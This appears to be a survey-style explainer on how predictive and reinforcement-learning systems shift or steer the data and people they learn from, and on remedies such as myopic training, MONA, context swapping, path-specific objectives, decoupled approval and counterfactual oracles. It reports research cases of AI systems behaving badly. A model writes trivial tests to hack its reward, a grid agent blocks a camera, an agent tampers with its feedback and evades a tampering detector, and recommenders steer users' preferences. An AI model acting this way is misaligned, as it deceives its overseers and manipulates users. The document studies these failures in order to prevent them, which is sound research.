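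With a single feature of variance 1, the mechanism takes one line. Let θ* be the true coefficient, and let the deployed model θ add bθ to it, so that a positive b reinforces whatever the model predicts. Under a ridge penalty of weight λ, retraining settles at

θ = θ*/(1 + λ − b).

If b is 0.2 and there is no regularization, the model learns 1.25 times the true coefficient θ*, because it fits its own influence along with the original relationship. A regularization weight of 0.2 recovers θ* exactly. If the influence works against the predictions, b is negative, and so is the best weight.

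With many features, a single weight cannot cancel influences of different strengths. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the remaining error is approximately the variance of b across features. These results assume plenty of data. When a model has more features than there are data points, Cyffers and colleagues find that an influence that reinforces existing trends can lower the error of the best regularized model. In this setting, they also find that the best weight rises with the strength of the influence when the data contain little noise and falls when they contain a lot.

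They tested the theory on data about house prices and law students, and with a neural network on a credit data set. They had to add the performative shift artificially because, they note, no available data set contains a real one. In the credit experiment, applicants whom the model would reject could copy features from other people. Accuracy dropped sharply as copying became more frequent. Regularization recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the best amount of regularization grew with the strength of the performative effect.

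The turnout example shows how a ridge penalty differs from a penalty on the shift. Suppose the forecaster retrains after every election, as in the sequence that settled at 0.625, but adds a ridge penalty of weight λ on the forecast itself. The sequence now settles at 0.25/(0.4 + λ). With λ = 0.1, it settles at 0.5, which best describes the undisturbed electorate and is a perfect result by Cyffers and colleagues' standard. But if the forecaster publishes 50%, turnout is 55%, so the population still shifts and the forecast is five points too low. With λ = 0.2, the sequence settles at 0.417 and turnout stays at exactly 50%, but only because of the numbers in this example. The ridge term would be the same even if citizens ignored the forecast.

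## Does hiding later effects from a learner remove the incentive?

To penalize a shift, a developer has to choose a baseline and estimate how people would respond to a model that nobody has deployed yet. Another approach avoids both steps by leaving the loss unchanged and arranging training so that a learner gets no credit for how its outputs affect its later inputs. A recommender may still change its users, but training does not reward it for making them easier to predict next month.

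Hiding later effects can only work on influence that takes time. In the turnout example, the forecast changes the election it is about, so a forecaster scored only on that election would still gain by publishing 100%. The method suits cases where the gain comes from later predictions, as when a news site drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict and is left with an audience that is easier to predict.

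### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues an incentive if it performs the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or data, or because it is unlucky.

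If some of a news site's readers are easier to predict than others, the site's recommender has an incentive to drive the others away. This incentive is hidden from a recommender that learns only from whether each reader clicked, because that feedback doesn't include its effect on who comes back. If the site runs twenty versions of the recommender and keeps the most accurate, the choice does depend on who comes back, which may reveal the incentive. The recommender might still not pursue it, for instance because learning which articles drive readers away is too hard.

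Machine learning developers already rely on hiding incentives. A model would score better on a test if it had memorized the answers, and developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. But the incentive still exists, and a later change to the training method can reveal it.

A myopic learner is trained only on the immediate result of each output. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, developers usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 makes the agent myopic. A learner that shifts its inputs can improve only its later performance, so a myopic learner should have no incentive to shift them.

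Krueger and colleagues built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether training that looks myopic really is. In each one, the learner can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and it passes if it ignores the later gain. The environments are so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue the later gain if training reveals the incentive to do so.

### A bad forecast that makes the next one easier

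In the supervised learning test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both come from normal distributions with mean 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers at any given step is 0.

If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected loss of 2 per step, 1 for each number. A learner that predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number, but from the next step on it has no loss on y₁, so its total is about 1.25 per step. Making an unjustified forecast for y₂ therefore lowers its overall loss.

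Ordinary training does not produce this strategy. The learner adjusts its predictions by stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small change after each example to reduce the error on that example. Each adjustment to the prediction of y₂ depends only on the current error on y₂, so on average it moves the prediction towards 0. The gain on y₁ comes one step later, so it doesn't affect that adjustment.

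### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on its last move and its present one:

| Last move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
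|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the present step and reduces reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A myopic agent should defect every time, which is the behaviour the test's designers want. Cooperating with oneself in this game means giving up reward now for easier conditions later, which the harmless-sounding term obscures.

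The agent does not observe its last move, and its policy is a single number that determines how often it defects. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely the more reward it earned, and set γ to 0.

### Adding an outer loop

Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. In their version, an outer loop ranks the learners after a fixed number of steps, called the interval, then overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Developers use the method to tune those settings, but it also copies the learned parameters. If a learner that predicts 0.6 for y₂ ranks highest, the outer loop copies that prediction to other learners.

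With this addition, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the rewards stayed the same. They failed more often when the interval was short, which gives the outer loop more chances to copy a successful learner. They also failed more often when the population was large, which makes it more likely that some learner will do unusually well by steering.

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. It ranks learners by their performance at the last step of the interval, and that performance depends on what they did at earlier steps. But learners also failed when the interval was a single step, so this can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward now.

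They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector now plays against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2, the lowest reward of the five. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 at the third step while the three cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and all five cooperate again within a few more steps. The outer loop therefore eliminates the myopic strategy, even though it ranks learners on only one step's reward at a time.

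To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer time scale is enough to reveal the incentive. They tested the correlation separately, with an algorithm that has no outer loop.

### Q-learning with no weight on the future

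Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, written Q, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the estimates were average immediate rewards, and had the agent choose at random 10% of the time so it kept trying both actions.

If the agent's last move were cooperation half the time regardless of what it does now, its estimates would be the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But if the agent mostly repeats its last move, its estimate for defecting comes mainly from the −1/2 in the top left of the table, and its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from the 0 in the bottom right. The agent can't correct for this because it doesn't know what its last move was.

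This does not make cooperation stable. While the agent is cooperating, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that, until the estimate for cooperating is higher again. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed close to −0.07 and the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. In the runs that passed, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

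Krueger and colleagues report failure in 3 of 5 runs, which overstates how fragile Q-learning is, since 10 of 30 runs failed in the full set of experiments. The failures also occurred only with a special start, in which the agent had one invented memory of defecting after a defection and its first step followed a cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, so they were not just due to slow learning. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often the problem would arise by accident.

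### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates several learners through copies of an environment so that none benefits from its own earlier effects. With N learners and N copies, learner i spends step t in copy

j = (i + t) mod N,

where "mod N" means that the count returns to the start after the last copy. The learner makes one observation, takes one action, receives one reward and moves on. If N is larger than the interval, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop ranks them. Whatever a learner did to improve a copy then benefits another learner.

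Population-based training ranks learners against each other, which puts a learner that invests in later reward at a disadvantage. A cooperator gives up 1/2 in reward at the present step and raises the next occupant's reward by 1, so it falls behind a rival that may replace it in the population.

Swapping reverses the outcome of the example with five learners, so that all five end up defecting. The defector moves to a copy where the last move was cooperation and again gets a reward of 1/2. A cooperator that follows it into the old copy gets −1 and is soon overwritten by a defector.

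Context swapping brought steering close to its level under ordinary training in both unit tests, and it made all the Q-learning runs pass. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with 10 learners and an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this. The outer loop overwrites two of the ten learners at every step, so it may soon fill the population with copies of the same few learners. A benefit passed to the next learner would then often go to one with the same policy.

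### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation in which a recommender can change both who uses a news site and what they like. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

- The simulation draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
- The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict which article the user will click, puts one type of article at the top of the page.
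- The user clicks on an article according to their type's interests.
- The loyalty of that type of user changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows a little.

The change in loyalty is a covariate shift, and the change in interests is a concept shift. Both occur under any recommender because the designers built them into the rules. The experiment therefore tests only whether an outer loop makes them larger or faster.

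Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. In the version with population-based training, they copied the most accurate recommenders every 10 steps. Accuracy rose faster than under ordinary training, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

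A more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, which would speed up both shifts even without steering. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can use the revealed incentive. The comparison only partly separates the effect of steering from that of accuracy, because a uniform audience also raises accuracy. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

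Context swapping did not help here. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and with population-based training it had no clear effect on the speed or size of the shift.

### Why swapping is hard outside the unit tests

Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the copies growing apart. All 20 audiences started out identical, but each changed under the recommenders that passed through it. A recommender that has learned to predict one type of audience may do badly with the next audience, so moving it between audiences interferes with ordinary learning as well as with steering. This can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because the copies differ only in their last move.

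Learners also return to earlier contexts. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10, the simulation met the condition that N be larger than the interval, but each recommender came back to its first audience after 20 steps. This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where a move's effect lasts only one step. Readers who have left a news site, however, are still gone 20 steps later, so a returning recommender finds the easier audience it helped create. Rotating through more copies postpones the return, but how many are enough depends on how long the effects last.

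The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. Readers in different groups talk to each other and follow the same events, so if a recommender changed opinions in one group, the change could spread to the group it serves next.

A company would struggle to create the copies because it has only one user base. It could divide its users into groups and rotate recommenders among them, but the groups would differ from the outset and users would keep switching recommenders. Many companies also serve essentially the same model to everyone, so rotation would only move each group between copies of that model, which would still benefit from any steering.

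### When a short horizon makes matters worse

Even a truly myopic learner may steer people, because some influence increases reward immediately. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues model a person's preferences as a reward function that the system can change. They examine how the system's influence depends on the training horizon, the number of steps over which its rewards count. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether a short or a long horizon is safer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that either can be, because the horizon affects influence in several ways.

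A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to manipulate them into a new preference, a system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps can't complete the process during training, so it can't learn that the process is rewarded.

A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile even when it lowers reward at first. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Leaving him alone earns a reward of 10 per step. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer, and each further one earns 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that maximizes total reward will convert him. They also prove a more general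 result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

However, a short horizon can also create the harmful influence it is meant to prevent, because the system ignores later losses. Clickbait gets more clicks than ordinary news at first, but it disappoints users, who then trust the recommendations less and click less in future. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a recommender with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it, while one with a longer horizon shows news. The researchers report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

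Lengthening the horizon may replace one kind of influence with another. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to account for clickbait's long-term drawbacks may also learn that addicted users are more valuable. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical and say that nobody has established whether current recommenders find such strategies.

There isn't always a single threshold, either. In one of their constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one. Real settings are unlikely to be so contrived, but a developer can't assume that a horizon that rules out one kind of influence will rule out the rest.

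### Long-term measures and retraining

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each item separately but score it by a long-term measure, as YouTube did in 2016 when it ranked videos by how long users were likely to keep watching in that session. In such a recommender, a model predicts the long-term measure for each item, but the rule that picks the item with the highest prediction looks only one step ahead.

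The company then retrains the predictor on data from users who have been following the recommender's choices, so the new predictions include the effects of what the recommender tends to show later in the session. A recommender that picks the best item by these predictions is slightly more far-sighted, and its data go into the next round of retraining. Many reinforcement learning algorithms likewise alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges to the policy that reinforcement learning over the full session would find.

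The effective horizon of such a recommender is therefore best treated as the horizon of its longest-term measure. Carroll and colleagues note that the effect may be weaker on real platforms, which make inaccurate predictions, have changing users, and filter and reorder the results. But the argument applies to ordinary retraining, which is far more common than population-based training.

### Myopic training of language models

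Researchers have also used myopia against a related problem, reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, divide reward hacks into those that need only one step and those in which an early step prepares a later one. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims at the multi-step kind. At each step the agent maximizes

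r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to make plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

They prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present state, immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. They define incentives in terms of the training objective, so they can say that myopia removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. Krueger and colleagues would say that this incentive is hidden if the same behaviour still improves the system's performance over time.

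In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so its tests determined how hard the coding task would be. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The myopic version earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both versions tried this strategy during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave the model an incentive to adopt it.

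A second experiment varied the agent's horizon. In a simple grid world with two boxes, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. The agent could collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with the other box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. If the approval is so noisy that the agent has to plan for itself, the developer has to find a horizon that is long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

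The method depends on the overseer judging actions before seeing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the reward that a frozen model obtained by finishing the task, multi-step reward hacking returned. This is a problem for recommenders, because companies usually judge them by what users do afterward. The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer about an action's consequences, and it can rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

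Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a myopic model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a model may learn something other than the goal of its training. It adds that training on text that language models wrote or influenced weakens the assumption that a model's predictions don't affect its own data. This resembles the retraining of recommenders, though the essay leaves open how much it matters in practice.

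Some recent training methods deliberately make language models less myopic. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains agents on sequences of tasks and credits each episode with the average of the rewards from that point on, so an agent benefits from preparing for later tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has a model attempt the same task several times and keep a transcript of its earlier attempts. The environment resets before each attempt, so the model can benefit from what it has learned but not from changes it made to the environment. Neither paper is about influence on people, and the reset would be hard to reproduce with people because a user who returns for a second conversation still remembers the first.

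## Can a predictor be scored on a population it did not shape?

Suppose a newspaper rates the turnout forecaster against the 50% of citizens who would have voted without a forecast, instead of against the actual result. The forecaster's expected loss is then

0.25 + (p − 0.5)²,

which is lowest at a forecast of 0.5. The turnout that the forecast produces does not appear in the formula, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing how many people vote. This score keeps the learning term of the performative risk and drops the steering term.

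The forecast still influences people. When the forecaster publishes a forecast of 50%, turnout is 55%. If the developer treats the gap as an ordinary error and retrains on each new result, the forecast climbs to 62.5%, where it stabilizes. To avoid this, the developer has to keep scoring the forecaster on the reference population, the citizens as they would have been without its influence. Once a forecast is public, nobody can observe that population directly. The developer can simulate it, or withhold some predictions and score only those.

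### Cutting a path out of the objective

The simulation approach builds on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. The nodes represent the agent's decision, the utility it maximizes and the other variables, and the arrows represent direct causal influence. In a recommender's diagram, one chain of arrows runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and from there to the clicks that make up its utility.

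An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more utility. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues give a test for this in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Whether the agent actually has the incentive then depends on the probabilities and utilities in the model.

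In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the test to design training objectives. They focus on delicate states, which are parts of the world that are hard to set a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers could write down which beliefs users ought to have, and it might be wrong to try. For other states, the difficulty is legal or practical. Rewarding an agent for moving a share price could amount to market manipulation, and an agent that can rewrite its own reward function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

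Let Z(a) be the course the delicate state takes after action a, and let U(a, Z) be the total reward from taking action a when the delicate state follows the course Z. An ordinary agent maximizes the expected value of

U(a, Z(a)).

A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. It replaces Z(a) with the course the delicate state would have taken under a default action ā:

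U(a, Z(ā)).

The formal definition subtracts U(ā, Z(ā)), the reward from the default action, but this term is the same for every a, so it does not affect the choice. When later actions matter too, the calculation assumes that the agent will follow its current policy.

In the diagram, the replacement deletes the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's action and the rest of the world. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still adapts to it. The newspaper's score for the turnout forecaster is a one-step case in which the action is the forecast, the delicate state is who votes, and the default is to publish nothing.

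### Barging

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person standing next to a river blocks the short way, and the person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
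| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A path-specific objective treats the person as still on the path even after the agent barges, so the short way earns nothing. The agent therefore takes the long way and earns 1.

In this example, a designer could have penalized the agent for barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's behaviour would score −1. The path-specific agent behaves well without the penalty, which is useful where nobody knows what to penalize.

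In a second version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges by mistake. At the next step it finds the person in the river, treats that as given, and takes the short way. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after deducting the fines it would have incurred. An agent that refused to take the short way after an accident would earn less, with or without the fines deducted. However, a path-specific agent would also have no reason to help the person out of the water, because it earns nothing from changing the person's position.

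### Three replacements, tested on the simulated news site

To use the objective, a developer has to estimate Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues proposed three ways to do this. They treated users' preferences as delicate and tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news-site simulation, in which population-based training made users' interests drift faster.

| Estimate | Value used for the delicate state | Version in the simulation |
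|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would follow from a default policy that the developer trusts | Preferences after uniformly random recommendations |
| State baseline | What an assumed rule for its natural evolution predicts | Each type of user likes its favourite kind of article slightly more at every step |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | Preferences at the start |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation of the whole system. The state baseline needs only an idea of how the delicate state usually evolves, and the fixed state suits cases where the delicate state changes little. Whichever estimate the developer uses must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive would return.

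Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that population-based training uses to decide which recommenders to copy. The new score measured accuracy on users with the replacement preferences instead of the preferences they had developed. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. They barely reduced accuracy and lengthened training by less than 15%. Context swapping, which rotates recommenders through separate audiences, eventually led to more drift than using no remedy, because it made the recommenders more accurate and greater accuracy speeds up drift in this simulation. It looked effective at first because it slowed learning.

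The simulated users' preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, because these users grow fonder of whatever they see. The path-specific objective removed the extra drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on users, but it could not remove the rest.

The objective was also designed to leave changes in users' loyalty unaffected. Farquhar and colleagues did not treat loyalty as delicate because they consider it acceptable for a site to win loyal readers through good service. But one of the two kinds of steering that worried Krueger and colleagues was driving away readers who are hard to predict. A developer who shares that worry could treat loyalty as delicate too, but the recommender would then get no credit for attracting readers by serving them well. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

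The simulation stores every user's preferences as numbers, so the researchers could look up how likely a user with the original preferences would have been to click. A real platform would have to infer that likelihood from clicks.

### What an experiment cannot measure

Better data would not fully solve that problem. In general, no experiment can identify a path-specific effect unless the effect takes a single step, no matter how many people take part.

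Suppose a recommendation persuades a user to spend another hour on a site. The objective should count the advertising revenue from that hour but not the change in the user's views. To calculate it, the developer needs to combine the revenue from a user who stayed with the views the same user would have had after leaving. A randomized trial can show what happens to people who stay and to people who leave, but it can't show both outcomes for the same person. In the diagram, this problem arises with any variable that the action affects and that influences the reward both directly and through the delicate state. Here, that variable is the time spent on the site, and the delicate state is the user's views.

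In a simulator, a developer can calculate the predictor's effect on a user by running the same user twice with the same random events. For real people, the developer has to add assumptions, which are sometimes only strong enough to give upper and lower limits on the effect.

A wrong estimate makes the forecast less useful, but it gives the forecaster no reason to steer turnout, because nothing the forecaster publishes will change the estimate. If the newspaper believes that undisturbed turnout is 45%, the forecaster will publish 45% and 52% of citizens will vote. Removing the incentive requires only that the estimate be independent of the system's actions.

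Farquhar and colleagues also mention that to draw the diagram, the developer has to decide where one variable ends and the next begins, and that the developer has to observe the delicate state at least in part. Both are difficult for something like a person's beliefs.

### Influence without a motive

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. This sense of stability is unrelated to performative stability, which means that retraining leaves a model unchanged.

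A state can be stable and still easy to manipulate. For example, making users type a confirmation before deleting a folder protects it from accidents, but not from an intruder who wants to delete it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many sides and can think for themselves. They add that a single counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable. If the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalize that user, a recommender will change the user's opinions even if it has no incentive to do so.

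In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Koen Holtman gives an example where removing the incentive does work. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each post about cats. The chance is 40% for a first post about pandas, but anyone who reads it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on the other four. Five cat posts bring in 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring in 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. A recommender that calculates clicks from the user's original opinions predicts only 0.66 for pandas, so it shows cats. Holtman adds that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the objective is.

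He was responding to a critique by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which describes a mobile game where an algorithm chooses opponents for new players to maximize their spending. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and much more expensive. A new player who loses to an expert with the flashy sword will overrate it and buy it. If the algorithm's score assumes that the player's original ranking of the items is unchanged, this trick doesn't raise the score, because a player with that ranking would buy the cheaper sword.

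But a match also changes other things, such as how well the player understands the game. The score can hold the ranking fixed and let that understanding vary, but in real players the two may change together. Suppose the defeats that teach a player most about the value of swords also make the flashy sword look best. An algorithm credited only for the teaching will still choose those defeats. Armstrong and Gorman argue that where such correlations exist, the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose.

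The researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that a system without one can still influence a variable as a side effect, and they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) later defined a broader notion, the impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable whether it serves the agent's goal or is only a side effect. Ruling out impact incentives would answer Armstrong and Gorman's objection, but far fewer systems would meet this condition.

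Path-specific objectives can also remove too much. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests them in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. Without any safeguard, a weak player learns to defend in order to look strong. When training excluded the player's influence on the opponent's decision, the player learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

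In the second game, one player knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The first player earns points only through the other's bet, usually by reporting the number truthfully and occasionally by misreporting it. Removing the first player's influence on the bet meant that its actions no longer affected its score, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the method prevents teaching and persuasion as well as deception. They had more success with shielding, which checks each new policy against a formal definition of deception and rejects those that deceive. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in games this small.

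The turnout forecaster avoids the problem because its score compares predicted turnout with actual turnout, which doesn't require anyone to respond to the forecast. A tutor's purpose is to change what a pupil believes, so it could not learn from an objective that ignored all its effects on the pupil's beliefs.

### Earlier methods that follow the same scheme

Several earlier proposals replace a delicate state with a substitute, though their inventors did not describe them that way. Farquhar and colleagues sort them by the substitute each one uses.

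*Agent Incentives* proposes a frozen preference model for recommenders. The developer learns a model of a user's original opinions, stops updating it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. This fixed-state version requires an accurate model of each person's opinions as they were before the recommender affected them. Holtman notes that showing each user only one post is one way to get suitable data, but that it would leave the platform with little to learn from.

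Counterfactual reward functions are a policy baseline for agents that learn what people want from people's behaviour and could therefore influence what they learn. The agent's reward is based on what it would have learned if it had followed a default policy. Context swapping is an imperfect policy baseline that uses other learners' diverging audiences in place of the undisturbed audience.

Decoupled approval uses a less obvious substitute. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns from a supervisor's ratings and can tamper with them. Ordinarily, the agent is rated on the action it takes, so an action that inflates ratings also inflates its own. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks for a rating of the other. It learns only from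 that rating.

Suppose an assistant can give answer A, which deserves a rating of 1, or answer B, which deserves 0 but improves the user's mood so much that any rating given afterwards rises by 10. An ordinary learner sees ratings of 1 for A and 10 for B, and learns to give B. A decoupled learner that currently gives each answer half the time receives the extra 10 points on half of its questions about A and half of its questions about B. The average ratings are then 6 for A and 5 for B, so it learns to give A.

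Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, because the effect then cancels out of the average update. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition, and steering people's tastes is probably one of them. If answer B instead makes the user fonder of answers like B, only the ratings of B rise. The averages are then 1 for A and 5 for B, and the decoupled learner gives B as well.

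One test of the method used a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average reward of 1.0. Agents that learned from approval of single actions, without decoupling, tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Decoupling reduced this to 6% and 12%, and the better of the two agents earned 13.7. An agent that could not alter its feedback also moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and earned 14.8.

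Most of the improvement therefore came from training the agent on one action at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The researchers also tried a penalty based on a trained tampering detector, but the agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it ended up tampering in 84% of episodes. The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is more reliable than most human supervisors would be.

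### Scoring only the predictions nobody saw

A developer who cannot simulate the reference population can create a small one by withholding some predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They worry that a capable oracle would choose answers for their effect on the reader. In their "counterfactual oracle" design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. When people see an answer, the oracle gets no reward for it.

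If E is the event that the answer stays hidden and I_E is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer o about a quantity F is

I_E · S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, a formula such as the negative squared error that gives a predictor the best expected score for reporting its actual estimate. The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of F given E, which is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of one diagram, one for the actual world and one for the world where nobody reads the answer. Only the second copy contains the reward, so no chain of arrows leads to the reward through the actual world.

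Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn between 0 and 25. With one, a company earns 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Its stable forecast, the one that would come true if published, is 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because even a perfectly trained oracle's published forecasts are too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit. This gives a mean squared error of about 19.

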